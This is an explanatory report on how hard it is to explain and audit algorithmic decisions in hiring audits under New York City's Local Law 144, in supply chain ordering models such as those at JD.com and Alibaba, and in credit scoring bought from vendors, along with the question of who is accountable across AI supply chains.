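In *Auditing Work*, Groves, Metcalf and colleagues (2024) interviewed 16 experts and practitioners working with the law. Auditors had great trouble getting the data for the ratios from employers and vendors, and people disagreed widely about who counted as a legitimate auditor. Sixteen interviews cannot show how often audits failed for these reasons, but they suggest that an employer that wants to comply could still struggle to get a sound audit.

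The city did little to correct this. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of the city's enforcement up to June of that year. City officials had checked the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations. *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, by Timko and Schmidt, reports that these concerned audit quality, auditor independence, data and methods, and public posting.

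Nobody has confirmed all 17. But the 32 companies came from lists of employers that had published an audit, so the comparison leaves out employers that published none.

The Comptroller's staff also made test calls to the city's hotline, and 75% of those about hiring tools never reached the responsible department. One caller was told to complain to the employer. The department replied that it had seen no evidence of widespread non-compliance and had limited resources. It accepted ten of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part, but declined to look for violations that no one had complained about or to research why it received so few complaints. Applicants may not know that a tool graded them, so a low number of complaints is weak evidence that employers are complying.

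### One rejection after a clean audit

Suppose the retailer gets a proper audit that uses only its own data, and the ratio for women is 0.97. If the stock controller asks why she got a "low", the retailer cannot answer from the audit report, which contains selection rates for groups but nothing about her.

The reason might be that the job posting asked for "inventory management", while she wrote "stock control", and the software did not treat these as the same skill. If men and women use the two phrases equally often, the mistake harms both equally and the ratio stays at 0.97. Someone could find the mistake by changing the phrase in her application and grading it again, as a lender can test a refused loan application, but Local Law 144 does not require this test. The notice to candidates must describe the qualifications and characteristics that the tool assesses, but a description such as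 "job-related skills" would not tell her much. The notice must also explain how to request an alternative process, although the city's rules do not require the employer to provide one.

A bad ratio doesn't explain any individual rejection either. If the men and women who applied to employer A were equally qualified, selecting women at the men's rate would have let through another 200 of the 700 women it rejected, but the ratio doesn't show which 200.

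### Replies from vendors and employers

Workday denies wrongdoing. It says its tools evaluate qualifications, not protected characteristics, and that customers control how they sort, review and reject applicants. Even if the tools evaluate only qualifications, they could still have a disparate impact. Mobley's CV lists Morehouse College, a historically Black college, and the plaintiffs argue that this could have indicated his race. The point about customer control is stronger, because employers do choose whether to enable a feature and how much weight to give it. But a recruiter who decides what to do with a "low" grade may still be unable to explain how the tool produced it.

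Vendors can also argue for keeping their bias tests secret. A company that expected every bad result to reach a plaintiff might run fewer tests, and applicants would be no better off. Houston Harbaugh advises companies to keep tests for legal advice separate from tests for regulatory compliance. If vendors did this, employers could ask to see the compliance tests without threatening the legal privilege over the others. Employers would need the vendor to agree to this in the contract.

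Employers can reasonably say that recruiters without software were never easy to audit. A recruiter with 400 applications and one afternoon might read the first 60 and keep no record of why she stopped. A tool at least applies the same method to everybody and records a grade for each applicant.

An employer can also do some of the auditing itself. CDF Labor Law recommends regular testing for disparate impact, and contracts that give employers access to their own scoring data and the vendor's test results. Employer A could find its 0.60 with a spreadsheet, even if the combined audit looked good, as long as it had recorded applicants' sex and kept the results. Checking the treatment of older applicants would be harder if it had never asked for dates of birth. It could estimate ages from graduation years, as Judge Lin suggested for Workday's customers, but some older applicants leave those off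 their CVs.

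## Questioning forecasts and orders in supply chains

Unlike a rejected job applicant, who can complain about a decision, a supply chain planner can usually change it. If a retailer's software proposes ordering 9,000 umbrellas, the planner can order 6,000 instead. Employers and lenders also override recommendations, but planners may do so dozens of times a day.

To override a recommendation well, the planner must have relevant information that the system lacks. She might hear that an outdoor festival is coming to town and add 500 umbrellas. If the system already uses a calendar of local events, she has counted the festival twice. She also needs to know what went into the recommendation, roughly how large an adjustment her own information justifies, and which number to change. This is much easier if she can see how the software got from a forecast to an order.

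### From a forecast to an order

Ordering software traditionally forecasts demand and then puts the forecast into a formula. Suppose the retailer expects to sell 400 umbrellas a week, has 300 in stock, and waits two weeks for a delivery, a delay known as the lead time. The formula is:

order = demand over the lead time + safety stock − current stock

Safety stock is a reserve in case demand exceeds the forecast. Here it is 1.65 × 100 × √2, or about 233. The 100 is the standard deviation of weekly demand, which measures how far sales typically stray from the forecast. The formula multiplies it by √2 rather than 2 because a busy week and a quiet week partly cancel out. The 1.65 makes the reserve large enough 95% of the time, if demand follows a bell curve. A retailer would choose 95% if being one umbrella short cost it 19 times as much as having one left over.

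| | Forecast of 400 a week | Forecast of 500 a week |
|---|---|---|
| Demand over two weeks | 800 | 1,000 |
| Safety stock | 233 | 233 |
| Target stock level | 1,033 | 1,233 |
| Current stock | 300 | 300 |
| Order | 733 | 933 |

If the order rises from 733 to 933, the planner can trace the extra 200 to a forecast that was 100 higher for each of two weeks. She may not know why the forecast rose, especially if it came from a neural network. But she knows that neither the stock count nor the safety stock caused the change, so she can go straight to the forecast.

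The breakdown also helps her see which number to correct. Current stock normally includes shipments on their way, and 200 of the 300 umbrellas might be in a shipment that has gone missing. In that case the retailer has only 100, and the right order is again 933. Raising the forecast to 500 would produce the same order today, but it would also make later orders too large.

*AI Agents for Inventory Control* (2026) describes an experiment in which people worked with a language model and a conventional ordering formula. The formula kept counting lost orders as stock in transit, and the language model did not always detect the error. Participants caught such errors and added to the model's recommended orders. They also ordered less than it recommended in summer and more as demand rose towards autumn.

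The software can undo a planner's change to an order if the forecast stays the same. If the planner adds 200 umbrellas for the festival but leaves the forecast at 400, the software will count the extra umbrellas as surplus stock the next time it runs and order 200 fewer. If the festival is still a month away, the retailer may be no better prepared than before.

Real formulas have more parts. Qi, Shi and colleagues, in *A Practical End-to-End Inventory Management Model with Deep Learning*, give a standard version that also allows for the time between orders and for unpredictable deliveries. If the lead time in the umbrella example had a standard deviation of half a week, the safety stock would be:

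1.65 × √(2 × 100² + 400² × 0.5²) ≈ 404

The order would then be 904. Raising the forecast to 500 would add 270 umbrellas, 200 for expected sales and 70 for safety stock. The safety stock grows because a late delivery loses more sales when demand is high. Few planners could work this out in their heads, but a spreadsheet can still show what each part contributes.

### Models that output the order directly

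Some newer systems don't use the formula. A direct-order model, which researchers call "end-to-end", takes in sales history, promotions, delivery records and current stock, and outputs an order quantity of 933. If last week's figure was 733, the output doesn't show how much of the extra 200 is due to demand, deliveries or stock. The planner could change the inputs one at a time or use feature attribution, but she would have to choose a point of comparison, as a lender does.

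To train such a model, Qi and colleagues used past orders from the Chinese online retailer JD.com. For each one, they used later sales and the actual delivery date to calculate the order that would have cost least. They then trained a neural network to predict that order from the information the company had when it ordered. The researchers suspect that errors in separate forecasts of demand and delivery time compound when a formula combines them. In their test on 24,333 food products, the direct model's costs were about 9% lower than those of the better of two forecast-then-order methods using the same kinds of network.

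JD.com also tried the model on real orders for 30 days in spring 2020. The average total cost of holding stock and running out of it was 40.4% lower than for similar products under the company's existing method. Marketing and retail staff had volunteered the products, so they were not chosen at random. The researchers matched them with others that had similar demand and delivery times, but the volunteered products already cost slightly less to manage before the trial. Allowing for that, the saving was still large, at about 37%.

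A second JD.com trial, in September 2025, covered snacks and cakes. Zhao, Yu and colleagues (2025) report in *ORPR* that a newer model cut holding costs by about 30% while keeping more products in stock. A planner who insists on the old formula because she can understand it might therefore cost her company a lot of money.

Both JD.com models produce a demand forecast alongside the order, but the forecast may not explain the order. Qi and colleagues suggest that staff can use unusual forecasts to find and analyse unusual orders. However, *JD.com Improves Fulfillment Efficiency with Data-driven Integrated Assortment Planning and Inventory Allocation* (2025) points out that the earlier model did not use its demand forecast to decide the order. The two parts of the network only shared some parameters. A planner who saw a forecast of 400 beside an order for 933 could not assume that the forecast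 had led to the order. In the model by Zhao and colleagues, the last stage of the initial training improves only the order and keeps the forecast for monitoring.

The 2025 JD.com paper describes a design that feeds sales forecasts into its stock targets. If a target turns out to be wrong, staff can check whether the forecast was wrong too.

Alibaba, another Chinese online retailer, restored part of the breakdown in a different way. *DeepStock* (Xie, Hao and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that since October 2025 has managed orders for all the products Alibaba itself sells on its Tmall site, across more than a million combinations of product and warehouse. The model uses reinforcement learning, which means it improves by trial and error. Standard versions of this method produce orders that are hard to interpret. According to Columbia Business School, where one of the researchers works,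 they may also fail to learn reliably that a warehouse full of stock doesn't need a large delivery.

Xie and colleagues had the network output a target stock level, then subtracted the current stock to get the order. For umbrellas, the planner would see a target of 1,233, stock of 300 and an order of 933. In the full version, the target is a weighted sum of four measures of past and forecast demand, plus a constant.

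These constraints made the design more readable with little or no loss of performance in Alibaba's tests, and they improved the results a lot with the training method Alibaba went on to use. Without the constraints, that method left products out of stock on about 10 percentage points more days, and goods sat in inventory about six days longer. With a different training method, the constraints made little difference.

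The structure explains only part of the order. A neural network with 190 inputs sets the weights, which can differ for every product and every day. Xie and colleagues add that the network could in principle learn to undo the structure. The planner can see that the target rose by 200 but may not be able to tell why.

Maggiar, Eisenach and colleagues at Amazon (2025) take a similar approach in *Structure-Informed Deep Reinforcement Learning for Inventory Management*. They build known properties of good ordering into their model, such as buying less when there is more stock, and say this can make it easier to interpret. *Deep Learning for Perishable Inventory Systems with Human Knowledge* (2026) compares a black-box network with one that learns a target level, and concludes that knowledge of inventory management can make deep learning more reliable.

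### Which overrides help

The largest study of planners' changes to AI forecasts found no benefit on average. *Evaluating human behaviour in response to AI recommendations for judgemental forecasting* (Khosrowabadi, Hoberg and Imdahl, 2022) examined 30 million forecasts made for a large European retailer in 2019, each for one product in one store on one day. Planners made large increases more often than large cuts, but the increases were often inaccurate and the cuts were generally more accurate. Price, freshness and discounts were important factors in the adjustments.

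One possible reason planners raise forecasts is that they get more complaints about an empty shelf than about a few leftover umbrellas. Erring on the high side can be sensible, but the safety stock is already supposed to provide that margin. A planner who raises the forecast from 400 to 450 to be safe adds 100 umbrellas to an order that already includes a reserve of 233. She might not do this if she could see the reserve.

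Even with an average of zero, the retailer could still allow overrides, letting planners make cuts freely but asking for a reason before accepting a large increase. *Algorithmic Decision-Making Safeguarded by Human Knowledge* (2022), which reviews earlier research, notes that adjustments can improve accuracy when the forecast is poor or the person has important knowledge that the AI lacks, though the benefit may depend heavily on context.

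Planners also seem to treat a forecast differently when they know it comes from AI. *Does AI Change How Demand Planners Adjust Forecasts?* (McKinley, Brau and colleagues, 2026) reports two laboratory experiments and an analysis of about 575,000 observations from a multinational retailer that was replacing a traditional forecasting model with an AI one. People generally lowered forecasts that were too high and raised those that were too low. But when a system performed poorly, they made larger corrections if it was labelled AI than if it was a traditional model that performed identically. They also adjusted less as the forecasts improved.

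The experiments are better evidence of the label's effect, because the retailer's forecasting system changed along with its name. A larger correction isn't always worse, since the right correction depends on what caused the error. If the forecast was 100 units too low because nobody had entered a one-week discount, and the discount is now over, the planner should leave the next forecast alone, but without an explanation she may raise it.

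McKinley and colleagues advise planners to step in only when they know about a special event that the system doesn't account for, such as a supplier strike, bad weather or a competitor's shortage. This is good advice, but a planner can follow it only if someone has told her what the system accounts for. Without being told, many planners would guess wrong about whether it includes the weather.

Human buyers at Alibaba could normally ignore the AI's recommendations, according to *AI vs. Human Buyers* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2023), but in a trial from August 2020 to November 2021 the algorithms' orders were final. Chicago Booth's *When Retail Buyers Panic, A.I. Keeps Calm* reports that during the pandemic disruption, products managed by people had both larger orders and more stockouts, mainly because large orders took longer to arrive. The algorithms did best on slow-moving products. People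 still had an advantage when a supplier shared inside information or when frequent promotions required coordination with marketing.

Before the change, one buyer might manage thousands of products and could not realistically question every order. With newer systems, even a single approval can be hard to check. *Flowr* (2026) describes an AI agent for supermarkets that drafts stock allocations, delivery sequences and truck schedules for many stores at once. A person approves the plan before warehouse teams get their instructions. If the plan sends one store less milk, the approver needs to know whether demand there is low or the truck was full. Without that information, she will probably approve the plan, as reviewers tend to do.

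### Defending a plan to colleagues

Planners remain responsible for the results. Supply Chain Management Review's *Opening the “Black Box”* (2023) notes that managers are unlikely to accept "the AI decided" as an excuse for missing stock or late deliveries. In *Towards Trustworthy AI in Demand Planning*, Zhu, Christensen and colleagues interviewed demand planners, who wanted to know why a system had made a prediction and what would happen if its inputs changed. Many had hunches about what drove sales but no way to test them.

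Finance staff ask similar questions because a sales forecast is also an income forecast. If the umbrella forecast rises from 400 to 500 a week for a 13-week quarter, the sales plan grows by 1,300 umbrellas, or $26,000 at $20 each. When the sales manager can point to a new discount as the reason, finance can examine the discount. A manager who can only point to the model may prefer to submit 400, even if 500 is the better forecast, because he will have to answer for any shortfall.

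*Dream small*, an article from the Swiss business school IMD, argues that general managers understandably resist AI plans that planners find hard to explain and defend. These managers have to link their demand plan to their financial plan, partly to get other departments to cooperate and partly so that they can't manipulate the demand plan afterwards. IMD expects AI to spread more easily in areas such as delivery routing, where the data are clearer and senior managers have less at stake. The article argues from experience and gives no figures on how often managers reject such plans.

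But if the sales manager changes 500 to 400 and gives no reason, the retailer has another decision it can't explain. Suppose customers want 480 umbrellas a week and the retailer runs out. If its records show only the final plan of 400, the AI gets the blame for a shortage that its forecast would have prevented. The retailer needs to keep the original forecast, the new one, the name of whoever changed it and the reason. Earnest, the student loan company, allegedly had much the same problem when its underwriters made exceptions without recording them.

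Unexplained overrides can also affect future orders. The model by Zhao and colleagues uses past ordering decisions as an input, and its developers can train it further on such decisions to teach it what experienced staff do. This is useful when staff ordered well for a big promotion. But the model could learn from a planner's guess about a festival that never took place, and without a recorded reason nobody would know to leave that order out.

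### Choosing and screening suppliers

Companies can also use AI to decide whom to buy from. Supplier-risk software might combine delivery records, accounts and news reports into a score for how likely a supplier is to deliver late or go out of business. Say the retailer's umbrella factory scores 71 out of 100, which the software labels "high risk", and the buyer moves the contract elsewhere. The score might be due to three late deliveries, or to a news story about the bankruptcy of another company with a similar name, and the buyer should know which before dropping the factory.

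A supplier may never learn that it was scored. It is also hard to check whether the score was right, because once the supplier stops getting orders, the buyer can't see whether it would have delivered late. Lenders have the same problem with applicants they refuse.

Research on readable models for this purpose is limited. *Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning for Interpretable Decision-Making in Supply Chain Management* (Genetti, Longobardi and Iacca, 2025) reviews one study that used decision trees, which are short series of questions, to classify suppliers by resilience. Another study compared a decision tree with a less readable model for predicting late deliveries. The tree was acceptable but less accurate, and the study concluded that the choice depends on whether a company cares more about avoiding expensive delays or understanding them.

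Genetti and colleagues had more success with their own decision trees. In simulations, the trees matched or beat other methods at choosing which orders a fictional company should outsource and at scheduling production for a real maker of laser-cutting machines. The results suggest that readable models can work well in supply chains, but they don't show how companies choose suppliers.

Public evidence on unexplained decisions is generally thinner for supply chains than for credit and hiring. A retailer that orders too many umbrellas bears most of the loss, so it has little reason to publish what went wrong. It doesn't have to send anyone an adverse action notice, and a dropped supplier has no equivalent of the hiring laws that let Derek Mobley sue Workday. Most of the field evidence comes from companies' own staff and their research partners, who have more reason to publish successes than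 failures. Xie and colleagues acknowledge that the published accounts from large online retailers, including their own, omit many details for confidentiality.

None of these field studies traces a bad order to its cause. Genetti and colleagues also find few studies of explanation methods in supply chains, partly because researchers have focused on whether AI improves performance. Outsiders therefore have no good way to tell how common untraceable failures are.

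### Checking forecasts against sales

Supply chain managers have good reason to worry less about explanations than lenders do. A retailer can find out within a week whether a forecast was close, while a lender may wait years to see whether a borrower repays. A planner can reasonably trust a system that has been right for two years without knowing how it works, and if it starts to go wrong, she can correct the next order.

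A company can also test an ordering system on past data before using it. The online fashion retailer Zalando (2026) replayed a year of data on about two million articles from roughly 800 merchants and compared its ordering engine with the decisions of professionals. In this simulation, which the company ran itself, the engine's sales value was more than a fifth higher. The comparison did not require anyone to explain individual orders.

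This works well for products that sell steadily and stay in stock. If the retailer has 300 umbrellas and sells them all, demand might have been 300 or 500, but a forecast of 300 will look perfect either way. The low forecast can then lead to another small order, and the low sales that follow will seem to confirm it. Alibaba estimates the missing demand from the time when a product sold out. If 300 umbrellas lasted four days of a seven-day week, for example, a simple estimate would be 525 for the whole week. This is sensible, but it assumes the last three days would have been like the first four.

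Direct-order models are harder to check in this way. A planner can't judge from one week's sales of 480 umbrellas whether 933 was the right order, because that also depended on the stock and the delivery time. The retailer can compare costs over many orders, as JD.com did, but the planner can't tell from a bad result which input to correct.

She gets few chances to learn from seasonal products. Five years of sales data include only five springs, and by the time a dry one shows that 9,000 umbrellas were too many, the umbrellas are already in the warehouse.

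## What buyers cannot see in a vendor's system

The planner who ordered 9,000 umbrellas could learn a lot by running the software again with a wetter spring in the forecast. Whether she can do this depends on her access to the system, meaning what evidence she can get about it and what tests she may run. A company that buys software depends on the vendor for both, while one that builds its own controls them itself. This helps explain why only 24% of UK financial firms claimed deep knowledge of the AI they bought, against 77% for their own.

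### What may be missing, and why

In the plumber's case, the lender may lack any of the following:

| Missing evidence | Question the lender can't answer | Likely obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Did the old loans include any for vans? | The vendor treats the data as confidential |
| Inputs used | Did her cleared debt still show as open that day? | Nobody saved them |
| Model version | Would today's model also give her 612? | The vendor doesn't report it |
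| Test results | How often is the model wrong about self-employed people? | The vendor keeps them private |
| Queries at scale | Which changes would have brought her to 640? | Price, or the terms of use |

A better contract would fix some of these gaps, but others are technical because nobody has the information in a usable form. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) notes that a supplier may not realise it has created a risk, and that some risks appear only when one company's component interacts with another's. A vendor may also have taken another company's model and trained it further on its own data. *AI Supply Chains* (Hopkins, Cen and colleagues, 2025) compares the result to a blended soup, because nobody can easily separate what each company contributed.

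Sometimes the vendor has the evidence but the buyer has no contractual right to it. Cobbe, Veale and Singh (2023), in *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains*, describe AI services that vendors sell on take-it-or-leave-it terms, at least to smaller customers. In other cases the vendor could share the evidence but has a commercial reason not to. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* considers commercial confidentiality the most likely reason that knowledge of risks stays with suppliers.

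These causes can be hard to tell apart. A language model's developer, a recruitment vendor and an employer can each add standing instructions, called system prompts, to a recruitment assistant built on the model. Each company sees only its own, according to *Position is Power* (2025). If the assistant starts marking down people with career gaps, the employer can check its own instructions but not the other two sets. The other companies could show the employer their instructions, even though the obstacle looks like a technical limit.

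A buyer may not even know which companies are involved in a vendor's system. For *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026) ran automated searches of public documents and used a language model to extract the links between organisations. They identified about 9,700 organisations in more than 13,000 documents, or about 4,500 after removing those that rarely appeared. They started from 36 developers of large models, so the map is most complete around those companies. It also leaves out private deals, which don't appear in public documents. A small firm that supplies income data to a credit-scoring vendor could easily be missing.

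### Explanations passed down a chain

A buyer that can't test its supplier's model has to rely on the supplier's explanation of it. Hopkins, Cen and colleagues studied what happens when every company in a chain does this. They draw the chain as a graph. Each point is a component, such as a dataset or a model, and each arrow runs from one component to another that uses it. In one of their examples, software that reads scanned documents feeds a text extraction tool, which feeds a model that predicts a candidate's quality, which feeds a hiring tool.

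The output of the finished product is:

f(x) = h(x, f₁(x), …, fₙ(x))

Here x is the applicant's data, f₁ to fₙ are the suppliers' models, and h is the company's own model. The company can explain h by testing it, but it knows about the suppliers' models only from the explanations the suppliers send. It combines those explanations with its own explanation of h using the chain rule from calculus, which multiplies the effects along each path and adds the products.

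Suppose a data company rates how regular the plumber's income is, a vendor turns the rating into a credit score, and another lender's model turns the score into a maximum loan. One more regular monthly payment from a client adds 2 points to her rating. Each rating point adds 5 points to her score, and each score point adds $20 to her maximum loan, so the extra payment raises her maximum loan by 2 × 5 × $20 = $200.

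If each company overstates its effect by 20%, the lender calculates 2.4 × 6 × 24, or about $346, which is 73% too high. The lender would tell a plumber who wanted to borrow another $1,000 that three more regular payments were enough, when she needed five. Anyone who checked only one company's explanation would find a 20% error and could easily think the problem was minor.

The theorem that Hopkins and colleagues prove is about random errors instead of errors that all lean the same way. It covers explanations that, like LIME, approximate a model with a simple formula near one applicant. The chain is a straight line of d companies, each with one supplier. The models are smooth, so a tiny change in the data has a nearly proportional effect, and there are limits on how strongly they react to their inputs. Each company's explanation contains random errors that average zero, have the same variance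 everywhere, and don't depend on anything further up the chain. The result is:

final error ≤ C₃^(d−1) × first error + C₄ × (1 + C₃ + C₃² + … + C₃^(d−2))

The first and final errors are the average squared errors in the explanations from the first and last companies in the chain. The proof shows that C₃ = C₁ + kσ², where C₁ is the limit on how strongly each model reacts, k is the number of outputs each model passes on, and σ² is the variance of the random errors. C₄ is kσ² multiplied by a limit on the size of the true effects.

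The bound on the error grows exponentially with the length of the chain only if C₃ is greater than one, although Hopkins and colleagues describe the error as growing exponentially. If C₃ is 1.5, the first company's squared error can be 3.4 times as large by the fourth company and 38 times as large by the tenth. If C₃ is 0.8, that error shrinks to about half by the fourth company and 13% by the tenth, and the errors added along the way total at most 5 × C₄.

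The researchers also show that the bound is tight, because the error reaches it when every model multiplies its inputs by the same number. The error in real products might be far below the bound, and the paper does not estimate C₃ for any of them. The smoothness assumption also fits poorly with gradient-boosted trees, which many lenders use and whose outputs change in jumps. The theorem is a good reason to worry about long chains, but a lender couldn't use it to work out how wrong its letters are.

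### What the simulation adds

Hopkins and colleagues also simulated chains in which each model could have several suppliers. The models were small neural networks trained on artificial data with 12 features. In each of 50 trials, the researchers explained the results for 100 inputs twice, first by running LIME on the whole system and then by combining the separate companies' explanations. The longer the chain and the more suppliers each model had, the more the two explanations pointed in different directions.

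The researchers then measured how much someone would have to do to reverse a decision by following each explanation. The combined explanation consistently required more. For example, an applicant might spend two years building up her credit history when paying down her cards would have got her approved by the summer.

The direction of this result is more credible than its size. The data are synthetic, the networks are tiny by commercial standards, and the researchers say they could have used untrained ones. The explanation of the whole system, which served as the benchmark, was estimated from only 50 or 100 altered inputs, so some of the disagreement may be noise in that estimate.

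A bigger limit is that the companies in this study never query their suppliers' models on a large scale. LIME typically needs hundreds or thousands of queries, and Hopkins and colleagues assume the cost would deter companies. At an invented price of 50 cents a score, 1,000 queries would cost $500, which is a lot to spend explaining the refusal of one $12,000 loan.

But a lender that can submit altered applications to the finished product doesn't need its suppliers' explanations, because every test runs through the whole chain. Ten well-chosen tests would cost $5 and could show whether the card balances or the old debt kept the plumber below 640. The theorem therefore applies mainly to buyers who can't run their own tests.

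A supplier's choices can also limit what a buyer is able to change. In a second experiment, Hopkins and colleagues trained more than 10,000 image classifiers by building base models under various fairness constraints and then adapting them. The stronger the original constraint, the worse the trade-off between accuracy and fairness in the adapted model. The adapter's choice of fairness rule made less difference. The models distinguished water birds from land birds in photographs, a very different task from hiring, but an employer could face a similar trade-off without knowing that it came from a company two steps up the supply chain.

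### When the vendor changes the model

A lender's decisions can change when its vendor retrains the scoring model, even if the lender changes nothing. Suppose a lender approves applicants who score at least 640, and 400 of its 10,000 monthly applicants score between 640 and 647. If retraining lowers every score by eight points, the lender will refuse those 400 people. A manager who doesn't know about the retraining might attribute the lower approval rate to weaker applicants.

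In the best-documented case, the supplier was the credit agency Equifax. CFPB's *Equifax Inc and Equifax Information Services LLC* records that the company put "test code" into a live scoring server and sold inaccurate credit scores. According to NCLC (2025), this happened in March 2022 and produced inaccurate scores for hundreds of thousands of people. The consent order, CFPB (2025), states that the scores went "to lenders and others" because of a coding error. Equifax had to pay a $15 million penalty, though this also covered its handling of consumers' disputes.

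A lender that bought one of those scores could have applied its threshold correctly, kept a complete file and still refused someone because of Equifax's mistake. A software fault caused the mistake, not a retrained AI model, so the case is little evidence of how often model updates go wrong. But a retrained model would have looked the same to the lender, which receives a score with no sign of what has changed in the system that produced it.

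A model can also start making different decisions without an update. Upstart, a US lending marketplace, uses AI to assess borrowers. Upstart (2025) told investors that in the third quarter of 2025 its models responded to economic signals by approving fewer people and raising interest rates, and its conversion rate fell from 23.9% to 20.6%. It made 428,056 loans that quarter. At the earlier rate, the same applications would have produced roughly 69,000 more loans, though some of the difference may be applicants who turned down the higher interest rates.

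Upstart's chief executive said in its results announcement that the platform was "performing exactly as designed", which may well be true. Upstart also has an index of the economic conditions its models respond to, so an outsider could work out roughly why approvals had fallen. But someone who applied with identical finances in June and August might have got two different answers, and nothing in her file would have explained the change.

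### Who answers for the result

Cobbe and colleagues note that when many people contribute to a result, it is hard to hold any one of them responsible. AI services make this old problem harder because the contributors work for separate companies. Each company controls its own part and can usually see only one or two steps along the chain, a limit the researchers call the accountability horizon. The customer doesn't know how the vendor built the model, and the vendor doesn't know how every customer uses it. Assessing the risks takes both kinds of knowledge, so often no company can do it reliably.

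Cobbe and colleagues also argue that vendors use contracts to keep control while avoiding responsibility. A vendor may disclaim liability for what happens through its service and still reserve the right to change or withdraw it at any time. Customers have little leverage, because a vendor with thousands of them can lose one without much harm, while a lender that has built its business around one score can't easily switch. They criticised the draft EU AI Act for this reason. If a customer used a service for a purpose its provider hadn't intended, the draft could have made the customer responsible for how another company had trained the model.

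Later studies mostly agree, although their evidence is fairly weak. *No One to Blame* (2026) finds that each boundary between organisations adds proprietary restrictions and gaps in documentation, and gives companies a chance to blame each other. One participant compared this to Boeing blaming a supplier for a failure. The comparison may understate the problem with AI, since an engineer can remove a faulty part from an aircraft and test it separately.

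*Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (Hopkins, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical hospital case. After a vendor updates its dictation software, the software transcribes certain medical terms less accurately for doctors with some accents. Another company's model uses the dictated notes to predict sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, so its predictions get worse too. That company loses contracts and may never learn why. Switching to a rival's sepsis model might not help the hospital if that model uses the same notes.

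The researchers expect the remedy to depend on who owns the components. A company that owned all of them could fix the fault more easily but would have little reason to admit it. An independent medical records company, connected to both the models and the hospital, might be better placed to notice the fault and press for a repair.

Buyers have more power than these accounts can suggest. The plumber's lender chose its vendor and its threshold, and it could have refused to buy a score it couldn't test. A large bank can negotiate terms that a small credit union can't. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* proposes dividing responsibility according to what each company contributed, knew, controlled and could have prevented, without reducing the responsibility of the company that uses the system. That seems fair, but it would require evidence of what each company knew, which is often the information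 the buyer couldn't get.

### Vendors' reasons for secrecy

Vendors have some good reasons for keeping evidence to themselves. A scoring company may spend years finding out which of 2,000 possible features predict default, and a rival with the list and the weights could copy its work within weeks. A buyer could copy the model without seeing inside it, by submitting hundreds of thousands of invented applications and training another model on the scores. It therefore makes sense to limit queries, but 50 tests a month would let a buyer check a good number of refusal letters and would be far too few to copy a complex model.

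A vendor can also protect its trade secrets while showing the details to a few of the lender's staff under a confidentiality agreement. Similarly, Dun & Bradstreet Austria must show disputed information to an authority or a court.

Vendors also worry that people will game a model once they know how it works. The risk depends on the feature. If a hiring tool gives higher grades to CVs containing the word "logistics", applicants can add it in seconds, and the grade becomes less useful. The obvious way to game a credit model that favours lower card balances is to pay off some debt, which also makes the applicant a safer borrower. The argument for secrecy is strongest in fraud detection, where the people being scored are trying to get round the model. Even then, it is a reason to keep details from applicants, not from the lender's own staff.

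The security argument is a convincing reason to withhold source code and full system logs, which might help an attacker or expose other customers' data. It is a much weaker reason to withhold error rates among self-employed borrowers. None of these arguments justifies withholding the model's version number, the date of its last update or the inputs used in the buyer's own cases.

### What a buyer can ask for

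Better logs are probably the easiest thing to ask for. Piernot, in *Who is responsible when the AI is wrong?*, writes that companies often record an AI service's inputs and outputs, but not the model version, configuration or thresholds behind a particular result. With those records, the plumber's lender could establish which model produced the 612. Earnest's settlement requires similar records, so at least one attorney general considers them practical. Somebody also has to be able to interpret them, and *Accountability Capture* (2025), a survey of organisations' record-keeping, notes that analysing a system is likely to take detailed knowledge of its design and operation.

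A buyer can also ask for notice before each new version. This would have warned the lender about the retraining that led it to refuse 400 more people. It probably wouldn't have helped with Equifax's fault, because Equifax couldn't have warned buyers about it before noticing it.

To catch that kind of fault, the lender could score the same set of test applications every day and look for changes. If a fault altered 3% of all scores, a varied set of 50 applications would have a 78% chance of including at least one affected score, and a set of 150 a 99% chance. The vendor would have to supply the test files, since a real score draws on credit records that the lender can't make up.

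The right to run tests has the best evidence behind it. In their lending experiment, Arcuschin and colleagues could detect the effect of religion only by submitting altered applications, which a lender without this right couldn't do. The chain simulation is weaker evidence because it used the explanation computed on the whole system as the standard of comparison, so that explanation could not have come out worse.

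Several buyers of the same product could also share the cost of an audit, which would suit small employers. Cobbe and colleagues describe AI services as consolidating around a few large providers, so one audit might cover many users. But pooled results can hide unfairness at individual employers, as they can under New York City's hiring law. A shared audit is better suited to what is the same for every customer, such as the training data and how the vendor tests updates. Each buyer would still have to check the results for its own applicants.

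The case for most of these rights rests on past failures and on reasoning about what would have prevented them. It would be more convincing to compare lenders that have the rights with lenders that don't, and count how many refusals each can explain correctly.

A buyer has the most bargaining power before it signs, while the vendor still wants the sale. Even a good contract covers only the vendor, which can't pass on evidence that its own suppliers won't share. If a lender's vendor buys income ratings from a data company, the lender should ask the vendor to get the same rights to evidence from that company.

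## Ownership and skills inside the organisation

Suppose the plumber's lender gets every right it wanted from its vendor, including the version number of each model and 50 test cases a month. Its staff still have to know about these rights, use them properly and have the authority to act on the results. In a large lender, that can easily take three people in three departments.

### The name on the register

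The lender's register of AI systems lists the head of lending as owner of the credit model. If the model goes badly wrong, she answers for it to the board and the regulator, but she has little power over it. She could order her staff to stop using it, but her six loan officers can't assess 3,000 applications a month by hand. She can move the threshold of 640 but can't change how the vendor calculates scores. An engineer could switch the model off in two minutes but has no authority to do so. The analyst who could explain the plumber's score of 612 works in another department and has never met her.

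*Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, a 2026 opinion article in American Banker, proposes testing whether a bank could name the person accountable for every AI agent in its critical processes "without making a phone call first". This is a good way to find systems that nobody owns, but the plumber's lender would pass the test and the plumber would be no better off. A harder test would be to ask the head of lending to run her department without the model for an afternoon and then explain one refusal from that morning.

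In the UK, the Senior Managers Regime lets regulators penalise an executive who failed to take reasonable steps to prevent a breach in her area. The Bank of England's *FS2/23* reports that respondents to a 2022 discussion paper thought this regime and firms' existing governance were sufficient to address AI risks. Firms that would have had to follow any new rules had an obvious interest in saying so. The regime will stay as it is after the Mills Review, the FCA's 2026 study of AI in retail finance, though A&O Shearman expects the regulator to clarify how the regime applies to autonomous AI (*Report issued by the Mills Review*).

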